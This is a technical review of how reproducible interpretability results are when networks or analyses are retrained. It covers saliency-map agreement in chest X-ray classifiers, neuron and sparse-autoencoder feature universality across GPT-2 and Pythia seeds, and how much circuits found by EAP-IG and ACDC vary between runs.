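SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)),

where μ is a map's mean, σ² its variance, σₓᵧ the covariance of the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Identical maps score 1. If y is simply twice x, each of the two factors is about 4/5 and the SSIM is 0.64, although both maps rank the pixels in the same order. Two blank maps also score 1, because only the constants remain. Software usually applies the formula to small windows and averages the results, so large blank areas can raise the score.

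### Retraining a chest X-ray classifier

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight attribution methods on two sets of chest X-rays, 10,675 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and 14,863 for pneumonia. For each disease, they trained two InceptionV3 image classifiers and one DenseNet121, which has a different architecture. They called agreement between maps from the two InceptionV3 networks repeatability, and agreement between maps from InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 reproducibility. All the classifiers started from weights trained on ImageNet, so this was a milder test than retraining from random weights.

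The networks were similarly accurate. On pneumothorax, the two InceptionV3 networks had AUCs of 0.889 and 0.907, and DenseNet121 had 0.909. (The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one.) On pneumonia, the three AUCs were 0.936, 0.940 and 0.927.

Arun and colleagues compared the maps' SSIM with two baselines. The low baseline was 0.5, the midpoint of the scale. The high baseline was the agreement between two networks trained to mark the abnormality itself, which was 0.976 for pneumothorax and 0.802 for pneumonia. On pneumothorax, only XRAI and Guided Grad-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM with finer detail, exceeded 0.5 after retraining, and no method did across architectures. The lowest scores were 0.176 for SmoothGrad after retraining and 0.169 for plain gradients across architectures. On pneumonia, XRAI, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM exceeded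 0.5 in both comparisons, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, did so only after retraining. XRAI scored highest in every comparison, and on pneumonia its score after retraining exceeded the high baseline.

The high baseline is a demanding target, because the marking networks learned from marked abnormalities, while the classifiers learned only whether each image showed the disease. The low baseline is too simple, because some methods produce similar maps for any image. Arun and colleagues' randomization test gives better reference points:

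| SSIM between two maps | XRAI, pneumothorax | XRAI, pneumonia | SmoothGrad, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same image, two InceptionV3 networks | 0.643 | 0.836 | 0.270 |
| Same image, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 | 0.487 | 0.754 | 0.184 |
| Same image, InceptionV3 before and after its weights were randomized | 0.814 | 0.723 | 0.253 |
| Random pairs of maps from one InceptionV3 | 0.631 | 0.646 | 0.315 |

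On pneumothorax, XRAI's maps of the same image from two networks were barely more alike than random pairs of its maps from one network, and less alike than its maps from a trained network and a randomized one. XRAI's high score on pneumothorax is therefore poor evidence that the two networks used the same areas. Its leading score on pneumonia, 0.836, is stronger evidence because it is well above both baselines.

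*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) had used the same kind of randomization to show that guided backpropagation could produce nearly unchanged maps after the network's learned weights were replaced with random ones. A method that only traced the edges in an image would also be perfectly repeatable. In Arun and colleagues' study, XRAI was the best of the eight methods at locating abnormalities, though networks trained to mark them did better. XRAI failed the randomization test on both datasets, while Grad-CAM passed. No method passed every test in the study.

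The researchers were surprised that, on pneumothorax, maps from SmoothGrad and from a smoothed version of integrated gradients each agreed more between InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 than between the two InceptionV3 networks. They did not explain why. Each comparison used only one pair of networks, so an unusual second InceptionV3 could have caused the result, and testing more X-rays would not rule that out. On pneumonia, maps from all eight methods agreed more after retraining than across architectures.

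XRAI's lead may also depend on the similarity measure. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), an earlier and shorter study of the pneumonia data, used rank correlation instead of SSIM. In that study, Grad-CAM rather than XRAI gave the most similar maps across architectures.

### Tests with more networks and other recipes

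Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 networks of each architecture from random weights. For each image, they divided the size of the networks' average map by the size of the variation around it. A ratio below 1 means the variation is larger than the average map. For ResNet18 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the ratio was 0.59 for gradients, 0.70 for integrated gradients and 2.36 for Grad-CAM. If the networks vary independently around the average, a ratio of s implies a similarity of about s²/(1 + s²) between two networks' maps, where 1 means the same pattern. That gives about 0.26 for gradients and 0.85 for Grad-CAM.

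Grad-CAM was the only method whose ratio exceeded 1 in any of the tests, although it fell to 0.82 for one architecture on another dataset. Giving every network the same starting weights reduced the variation in gradient maps but did not remove it, so the random order of the training data matters too. Averaging the maps of n networks produces a much more stable map, raising the ratio by a factor of √n (about 5.5 for 30 networks), but the averaged map no longer explains any single network's decision.

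Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, went beyond new seeds and trained two ResNet50 networks on separate halves of a million ImageNet images. They also compared torchvision's two ResNet50 checkpoints, which have the same architecture but different training recipes. Besides SSIM, they measured the overlap between the 500 highest-scoring pixels of the two maps, as the number of shared pixels divided by the number in either set:

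| Method | SSIM, different data | SSIM, different recipe | Overlap, different data | Overlap, different recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.163 | 0.150 | 0.061 | 0.050 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.270 | 0.259 | 0.085 | 0.072 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.729 | 0.110 | 0.070 |

Grad-CAM looks stable by SSIM, but an overlap of 0.110 means that only about 100 of the 500 top pixels are the same. Ye and Farnia attribute its high SSIM to its concentrated, block-like patterns. But the overlap score may understate Grad-CAM's stability. For a standard 224-pixel image, ResNet50's last feature map is a 7 × 7 grid whose cells each cover 1,024 pixels, so the top 500 pixels would fit inside one cell. If the peak moved to the next cell, the overlap could fall to almost zero even though the map still highlighted the same animal.

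Ye and Farnia also found that smoothing doubled the overlap between gradient maps from networks trained on different data, from 0.061 to 0.122. But more smoothing moves a map further from the network's actual gradients. Even a blank map would be perfectly stable, so stability alone doesn't show that a map reflects the network.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, in *Agree to Disagree*, used a stricter measure. They trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks had produced a map, and scored consistency as 100% if it could only guess and 0% if it was always right. Neural networks that differed only in seed, data order or dropout (the random switching-off of units in training) averaged about 33%, though their accuracy hardly changed. Support vector machines, classifiers whose training problem has a single best solution, scored 94%. But a small, regular difference in a few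 pixels could let the classifier identify a network, so a low score doesn't show that a person would read the maps differently.

### Changing only the final layer

Attribution maps can change substantially even if most of the network stays the same. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze pretrained image networks and trained only a new final classification layer, using two different losses (measures of the error that training reduces). Cross-entropy, the usual choice, compares the classes with each other, while binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

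The test used grids of images from different classes and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the image of that class. With layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back through the network layer by layer, using binary cross-entropy as the loss raised this share from 52% to 92% for one pretrained network and from 19% to 51% for another. The choice of loss affected the maps more than the method of pretraining did. Binary cross-entropy did not consistently improve Grad-CAM maps on conventional networks.

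Gairola and colleagues suggest that the cause is that the usual loss doesn't change when the same amount is added to every class score. Suppose a picture contains a dog and some grass, and each produces one feature with an activation of 1. The final layer gives these features weights of (2, 0) for "dog" and (0, 0) for "cat", so the scores are 2 and 0, and the map for "dog" highlights only the dog. Adding 3 to the grass weight of both classes changes the scores to 5 and 3, which give the same probabilities. But the map for "dog" now assigns 2 to the dog and 3 to the grass.

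Both layers give the same cross-entropy loss, so minimizing it does not favor the first. In an example from Gairola and colleagues, two equivalent layers put 65.7% and 11.9% of the attribution on the right image. The networks give the same probabilities for every image, so the difference between their maps cannot come from different evidence for their predictions. In the dog and cat example, attributing the difference between the "dog" and "cat" scores removes the problem, because it assigns 2 to the dog and 0 to the grass with either layer. Attributing score differences also removed the problem for the components of language models.

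In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) also froze pretrained networks and trained ten new sets of final layers on each of six architectures to predict how authentic people had found AI-generated images. Grad-CAM maps from models that shared a frozen network had an average correlation of 0.99 for four architectures, 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161. Correlations between maps from different architectures were much lower.

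Similar predictions did not guarantee similar maps. The retrained versions of DenseNet161 agreed more closely in their predictions than those of VGG16 (correlations of 0.90 and 0.84), but less closely in their maps (0.78 and 0.99).

In one case, the researchers had evidence, independent of the attribution maps, that the networks really differed. The predictions of VGG16 and VGG19 mostly followed the images' technical quality. After the researchers removed the effect of quality, these predictions barely correlated with the authenticity ratings (0.01 and 0.03), while those of the other four architectures kept correlations of 0.15 to 0.24. The Grad-CAM maps of the two VGG networks also differed from the rest, as expected if the maps are faithful.

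### When should two maps agree?

Two accurate networks can use different evidence, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. Arun and colleagues point out that a chest tube in an X-ray implies a pneumothorax, although much of the tube may lie outside the diseased area. If one network relies on the tube and another on the lung, faithful attribution maps should differ.

How closely attribution maps should agree after retraining depends on what they are used to show. A map that explains why one network misclassified an image only has to be faithful to that network, so it doesn't need to match a retrained network's map. But if a researcher wants to learn which signs indicate a disease, a sign that appears in only one network's map is weak evidence. Woerl and colleagues make a similar distinction, stressing that variation doesn't make the maps wrong but concluding that they must sometimes be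 incomplete.

Claims about whole datasets may be more stable than single maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) looks for shortcuts, such as reliance on irrelevant marks, by comparing how networks rank the regions of an image. Its correlations were stable across seeds, even though individual maps can vary.

Researchers need to measure an attribution method's own randomness before blaming retraining for differences between explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) does this for SHAP, a method that estimates each input's contribution by sampling combinations of inputs. The study varies the network's seed while keeping the explanation's seed fixed, then does the reverse. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on two small datasets of tabular records, while SHAP's sampling caused more on two larger ones.

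The next step is to compare the networks' predictions image by image, because networks with similar accuracy can still make different predictions. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of X-rays could disagree on 0% to 20% of them, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Different maps are unsurprising where the networks disagree, but networks can also make the same prediction based on different evidence. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds different attributions even when it considers only cases where the models agree, for example between linear models and models built from decision trees.

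A deletion test can help to explain the remaining differences. Suppose network A's map highlights the chest tube and network B's highlights the lung. The researcher covers each area in turn and runs both networks:

- If covering the tube affects only A and covering the lung affects only B, the networks use different evidence and both maps are right.
- If covering either area affects both networks, they share the evidence and each map has missed part of it.
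- If neither area matters more than a random area of the same size, the maps are probably wrong, unless each network can fall back on other evidence. Covering both areas together would test for that.

Arun and colleagues reported the accuracy of their networks but not how often the networks agreed on individual X-rays, and they did not run a deletion test. Their low scores show that the maps changed, but without these measurements it is unclear whether the methods were unstable or the networks used different evidence.

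The test should measure probabilities or differences between scores rather than a single raw score. In the dog example, covering the grass lowers the second network's "dog" score from 5 to 2, which seems to confirm its misleading map, but the probability of "dog" doesn't change.

In deletion tests, an attribution map should beat both random noise and a map from a randomized network. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) found that maps from a completely randomized network did slightly better than random noise, probably because the architecture favors some parts of an image. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends using both randomization and deletion tests for Grad-CAM, reporting the layer used, and comparing the maps with experts' annotations.

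## Do the same features reappear in a retrained network?

Explanations of the same image can differ between two accurate networks even if both networks contain the same kinds of features. The universality hypothesis is that separately trained networks learn the same features. How well the evidence supports this hypothesis depends on what counts as a feature and how closely two features have to match.

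### The claim and its early evidence

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks. The third was universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called all three claims speculative and compared them to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which proved badly wrong. They described their evidence for universality as "anecdotal" because they had not yet done enough work comparing networks.

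Olah and colleagues tested curve detectors in InceptionV1 by measuring their responses to artificial curves. Each unit fired only for curves near its own orientation, and not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotated natural images that activated one unit, its response faded as the unit for the next orientation began to fire.

For AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, the article shows only pictures of the corresponding units. Pictures are a weaker check because many units look like curve detectors but respond to circles, spirals or other shapes that contain curves. Olah and colleagues also mention seeing some of the same low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, and repeatedly in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. The ImageNet observation comes closest to a retraining test, but they don't say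 how many networks they trained or how many features reappeared.

High-low frequency detectors, a less obvious feature, respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, such as a sharp object against a blurred background. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, found fifteen of them in one layer of InceptionV1 and similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through each network. They measured responses to artificial patterns only in InceptionV1.

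For some other networks, however, they examined the weights as well as the pictures. In InceptionV1, the weights entering these detectors fall into two groups, one from neurons that respond to fine textures and one from neurons that respond to smooth ones. Each detector arranges the two groups on opposite sides. The researchers found the same two components in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. A narrow layer may make the separation unusually clean in InceptionV1, but the separation also appeared in networks without such a layer. This shared weight structure is better evidence than matching pictures because it concerns how the networks compute the feature.

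InceptionV1 may not be the most typical network to start from. The Distill researchers found mostly edge and color-contrast detectors in the first layer of every vision model they looked at, but described InceptionV1's as messier than the others. They suspected that its early layers had not trained very well because the network predates batch normalization.

This evidence shows that certain features exist in several networks, but it doesn't establish what share of a network's features recur. Olah and colleagues left open whether these low-level features were typical in this respect.

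### Matching neurons by their activations

To measure the share, researchers need a rule for deciding when two neurons match. A common one is to correlate activations on the same inputs, as Li and colleagues did, and keep each neuron's best match. Suppose that networks A and B have two neurons each, with these activations on four tokens:

| Neuron | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
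| A1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

A1's best match is B1, with a correlation of 1, although B1's activations are three times as large. A1 has a correlation of 0 with B2. A2 has a correlation of 0.71 with both B1 and B2.

A score of 0.71 is hard to judge without a baseline, because among thousands of neurons, some neuron will correlate fairly well with almost anything. One baseline comes from replacing B's neurons with random mixtures of them and searching for the best match again. Here, the mixtures could be B1 + B2, with activations (12, 6, 6, 0), and B1 − B2, with activations (0, 6, −6, 0). A1's best correlation with a mixture is 0.71, so its excess over the baseline is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. A2 matches B1 + B2 perfectly, so its excess is 0.71 − 1 = −0.29.

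Network B therefore contains exactly the information that A2 carries, but no single neuron in B carries it. The excess correlation measures whether two networks divide their information among neurons in the same way, so a low value doesn't show that the information is missing.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, applied this method to five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. They ran the models on 100 million tokens and compared each neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four. For each of those four models, they took the neuron's highest correlation with any single neuron and subtracted its highest correlation with a random mixture of neurons. They called a neuron universal if this difference, averaged over the four models, was above 0.5.

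In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.27%) passed, although the paper also gives the share as 1.23%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principled threshold exists, and a lower one would have given larger shares. A neuron's best match scored on average only 0.049 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar one, so the low figures don't come from one unusual partner model.

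They chose models that differed only in their seeds because they considered this the smallest possible change and therefore the most favorable test. Networks with different training data or architectures should share even fewer neurons.

The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. They were inactive most of the time and occasionally fired strongly. Some responded to a single word, to any token following a comma, or to medical text. For 18 of the 26 English letters, the researchers found a universal neuron that responded to the letter itself and, less strongly, to tokens beginning with it. Many universal neurons were near-duplicates of one another, so they represent fewer distinct features than there are neurons.

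A neuron's best match also tended to be at a similar depth in the other model. Its layer can therefore still help locate that match after retraining, even though its index within the layer does not.

Broader patterns were much more consistent across models than individual neurons were. In all five GPT-2 Medium models, neurons that raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years, became more common after about the middle layer. Near the final layer, neurons that lower the probability of such a set were more common. Five Pythia models of different sizes showed largely the same pattern. A claim about which kinds of neurons occur at which depth can therefore replicate even when most individual neurons have no close match in another model.

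Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, examined five GPT-2 Small models at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps. Universal neurons mostly remained universal from one checkpoint to the next, especially in deeper layers, and ablating them significantly changed the models' predictions. Persistence within a run is an easier test than reappearance in a new run, because each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before. Still, this persistence suggests that the result does not depend on exactly when training stopped.

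### Features that no single neuron represents

If features are often spread over several neurons, as in the example of A2, counting matched neurons will underestimate what networks share. A real case is InceptionV1's layer mixed3b, which has curve detectors but no neuron that responds to curves at certain orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained an SAE on part of this layer and tested its features on artificial curves. Some features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves at several of the missing orientations.

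The SAE also split a neuron that responds to curves in two very different directions. It produced a feature for each direction and a third that responded to both. When Gorton trained SAEs with a stronger penalty on the number of active features, the third feature weakened and the other two grew stronger, so the third was probably a flaw of the SAE.

Suppose a retrained network had a neuron for one of the missing orientations. A comparison of neurons would count it as new, but a comparison of SAE features would match it to a feature in the original network. The share of features that two networks have in common therefore depends on whether one compares neurons or SAE features. Gorton offers these results as examples rather than a systematic survey, so they don't show how much that share would change.

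Before starting, Gorton compared Lucent's copy of InceptionV1 with the TensorFlow original and found differences in local response normalization, the layer whose formula differs between the two frameworks. These differences significantly changed the model's behavior, and Gorton corrected them. Without the corrections, the new features might have come from a slightly different network than the one in the Distill articles.

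Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and combine them using attention. Their neurons are harder to interpret than those of convolutional networks, but SAEs make it possible to look for curve detectors in them too. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes SAEs trained on every layer of three vision transformers, with 6,600 features labeled by hand. The researchers repeated the Distill measurements with artificial curves and found that each curve detector in the second layer of one model responded to a particular angle, and that together the detectors covered all angles. This is stronger evidence than the pictures from 2020 because it relies on measured responses in a very different architecture.

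The researchers also traced the inputs to a feature that detects the upper half of a curve. Color-contrast features fed a line detector, line detectors fed a simple curve detector, and lines and curves together fed the final feature. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in a similar order. But the comparison is based on only one circuit. The method also estimates connections from gradients, averages over image positions and bypasses the attention layers. It shows which features contribute to which, but not whether they have the same spatial arrangement as in InceptionV1. Some early features are specific to transformers. One corner detector, for example, responds only when the corner lines up with the grid of patches.

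### Training the SAE again on the same network

SAE features avoid some of the problems of neurons, but they depend on the random seed used to train the SAE. If researchers retrain only the SAE, any change in the features comes from the SAE, because the network is the same.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that SAE training was robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025) got a much less favorable result in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order.

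Both SAEs describe activations of the same network, so their features can be compared directly as directions. Each feature has an encoder direction, used to detect it, and a decoder direction, used to rebuild the activation. Paulo and Belrose compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They paired the features one to one to maximize average similarity, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner for both directions and a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

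Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The threshold for counting a feature as shared, a cosine of 0.7, is not especially strict, since it allows an angle of about 46 degrees. But it is far above chance, because two random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of Pythia-160M, typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value.

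The share of unmatched features fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the trend better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some features would remain unmatched even with many more seeds.

Unmatched features were harder to interpret on average, but some had convincing explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A language model using this explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where the feature was active. The feature's assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else. A feature can therefore have a good explanation and still be absent from another SAE.

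### Why the figures for SAEs differ

The type of SAE explains much of the disagreement with earlier work. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They also compared several types of SAE with 16,384 features each:

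| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

A ReLU SAE learns to use few features because training penalizes feature activity. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, and a TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations. The ReLU SAE was the most stable of the three but reconstructed the activations least accurately. Paulo and Belrose, whose main results came from TopK SAEs, also found more overlap when they used ReLU SAEs. They note that earlier reports of over 90% overlap came from smaller ReLU SAEs.

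The size of the SAE also affects what share of its features reappears. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an SAE with only 15 features, trained with five seeds on a 7-billion-parameter model. On average, 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) matched between runs. Longer training increases the overlap, but in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting the share of unstable features leveled off at about 8% even after 10 billion tokens.

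Unstable features also had less effect on the model. They fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and their explanations more often referred to punctuation or fragments of words. To allow for their rarity, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. This still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable features did.

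Unstable features are not simply noise, because as a group they occupy largely the same region of activation space from seed to seed. This region has fewer dimensions than the one the stable features occupy. Two SAEs can describe it with different features, just as different pairs of directions can describe every point on a flat map. The researchers tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it accounts for all of them in GPT-2.

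Comparing whole sets of features can suggest much more agreement than matching individual features. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two ReLU SAEs trained with different seeds on a one-layer language model scored 0.92 out of 1 on a whole-set measure. That score supports a claim about the space the features span, but not about any individual feature identified by its number.

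A control with a randomly initialized GPT-2 strengthens the stability results. SAEs trained on this network could still produce features with high explanation scores, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Checking whether features reappeared across seeds therefore revealed a problem that the explanations had missed.

### SAE features in different models

When researchers compare SAE features between models, both the network and the SAE differ. They can no longer compare feature directions directly, because the coordinates of one network's activations have no fixed relation to another's, so they go back to correlating activations on the same text. *Towards Universality* (2024) matches each SAE feature in Pythia with the most highly correlated feature, over a million tokens, in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

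A weak match between two models' SAE features is not enough to show that the models learned different features, because the mismatch could come from the SAEs. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) compared separately trained SAEs from four language models, and they note that such SAEs disagree on most features even when only the seed differs. The comparison therefore needs a control in which only the SAE changes.

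Their comparison also does not measure the effect of a new model seed, because the four models (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3) come from different families and use different tokenizers. To isolate the seed, researchers would need to train one architecture twice on the same data, changing only the seed, then train several SAEs on each copy and compare feature matches between the copies with feature matches within each copy.

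Such a study also has to train its SAEs from different seeds. Two SAEs may end up with similar features partly because they started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, had started from the same seed. They suspect that this helped an earlier study match features between neighboring layers.

Ognev and colleagues also trained one set of features for all four models, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. This shared SAE explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did, and its feature activations were 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models. Reconstructing one model's internal activations from another model's feature activations explained 74.9% of the variance on average, compared with 79.9% when they came from the same model.

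These models therefore share a lot of structure, even though separately trained SAEs describe it differently. But the training procedure directly rewards features that work across models, so the high correlations are partly a result of the training. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a common set of features can be learned for these four models, which is weaker than claiming that each model has learned the same features on its own.

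## How much do circuits vary when only the analysis is repeated?

Retraining an SAE on an unchanged network can replace more than half of the SAE's features. Circuit discovery can also produce a different circuit when researchers repeat it on the same weights with new examples, another seed or different settings. In both cases, this variation is the baseline for any comparison between networks.

### Measuring overlap

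Automated methods usually treat a transformer as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge connects two nodes if one reads the other's output. A circuit is then a set of edges, and the usual way to compare two circuits, A and B, is the Jaccard index, also known as intersection over union (IoU):

J(A, B) = (edges in both) / (edges in at least one).

Two 100-edge circuits that share 60 edges contain 140 distinct edges in total, so they score 60/140, or about 0.43. In a network with 10,000 edges, two random circuits of this size would share about one edge and score about 0.005.

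The score expected by chance rises with the size of the circuits. If each circuit contains a random fraction p of the network's edges, the expected score is about p/(2 − p), which is 0.18 when p is 0.3. Differences in size also limit the score, so a 50-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 100-edge one scores only 0.5.

For K runs, researchers average the index over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs:

mean agreement = 2/(K(K − 1)) × the sum of J over all pairs.

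The average can hide distinct groups. If 10 of 20 runs find one circuit and the other 10 find a completely different one, 90 of the 190 pairs score 1 and 100 score 0. The average is 0.47, the same as if every pair overlapped by about half.

### Resampling the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). EAP-IG estimates the result of activation patching for every edge without patching each one separately. Some attribution maps also use integrated gradients, but EAP-IG scores edges instead of pixels and takes a corrupted prompt as the baseline. It averages each edge's scores over all prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges.

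The study used GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: identifying which of two people receives an object, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year. The researchers created 100 new datasets by bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts from the original dataset with replacement. They also generated new datasets of the same kind and paraphrased the prompts, except in the verb task. The last column below averages the five combinations of model and task that have results for all three tests:

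| What changed | Mean Jaccard, all results | Mean Jaccard, same five combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean score over at least 100 bootstrap samples is 0.8 or higher. Only one of their eight combinations of model and task met this threshold: GPT-2 on the verb task, which scored 1.00. The lowest score was 0.33.

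Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones, which is surprising. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original prompts, with some repeated, so it carries less information, but this may not fully explain the difference. For Llama-3.2-1B on the task with two people, the circuit's answer differed from the full model's on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap runs and on only 15% in the runs with new datasets. Such a large gap suggests that the two sets of runs also differed in some other way.

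Part of the variation comes from the network itself. Even with exact measurement, an edge's effect in GPT-2 varied across prompts by about half its mean. With EAP, a simpler version of the method, the variation often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts still leaves an uncertainty of about 10% of the mean. Edges near the cutoff whose true effects differ by less than that can easily swap ranks, while the strongest edges stay in the circuit.

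The results for the task with years fit this explanation. The researchers varied several settings at once and obtained 330 circuits from GPT-2. Only 464 of GPT-2's 32,491 edges appeared in any of the circuits, and 44 appeared in at least half of them.

Changing the settings could also produce very different circuits that worked about equally well. On the same task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the most central of seven circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% of prompts. Another circuit, whose overlap with the central one was only 0.09, disagreed on 20%.

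### Different edges with a shared core

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. In their main task, copying, a prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and the model should continue with the target. They took the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They drew three datasets for each of the five conditions.

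They found circuits in five Pythia models with ACDC, a method that goes through the edges one at a time and removes each one whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. This gave 75 circuits. The chance scores below follow from the circuits' average sizes:

| Model | Chance | Same condition, new dataset | Different conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.18 | 0.795 | 0.763 |
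| Pythia-160M | 0.07 | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.02 | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.05 | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.01 | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Circuits for the same condition overlapped only slightly more than circuits for different conditions, so the last column alone is not enough to conclude that Pythia-1.4B copies rare and common words in different ways. Despite the low overlap, a circuit found on one dataset was about as accurate on another from the same condition, with ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

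Bayat Makou and colleagues then looked for a core of shared edges. The edges found in all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. Including every edge found in at least three closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in all models except Pythia-70M, where the estimate was unreliable. A small replication on verb agreement gave a similar result. Most of a circuit's accuracy therefore comes from the edges that most circuits share, which can be a much larger set than the edges they all share.

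Edges found in only one condition could not do the task alone, but they helped in every condition. In Pythia-1.4B, adding them to the core of edges found in all conditions raised accuracy by 0.756 on the words they came from and by 0.733 on the other words. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 0.010.

Redundancy can explain this. Suppose two edges carry the same signal and either is enough. ACDC tests one, drops it because removing it has little effect, and must then keep the other. On a slightly different dataset, the effect of removing the first edge may just exceed the threshold, so ACDC keeps it and drops the second, which gives a different circuit for the same network.

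The way a circuit is tested can hide these differences. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component in a circuit, rather than only the edges that the discovery method selected. This restores most of the missing edges, so an incomplete circuit looks almost complete. In Pythia-1.4B, it raised the accuracy of the all-condition core by 85 percentage points.

The evidence that the frequency bands use the same computation is strong for edges between components, but the researchers did not test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component. Accuracy was slightly higher, by 0.016 to 0.029, when they added a condition's own edges rather than another condition's. This difference disappeared when they set removed activations to zero instead of replacing them with activations from corrupted prompts, but the larger models were then close to failing the task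 altogether.

### Repeated runs on images

Circuits in image networks also vary with the examples used to find them. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) adapted ACDC to vision transformers. For each of ten image classes, they found 20 circuits, each from a different sample of 128 images. The mean overlap between circuits for the same class was between 0.6 and 0.8, and 34.5% of the edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable.

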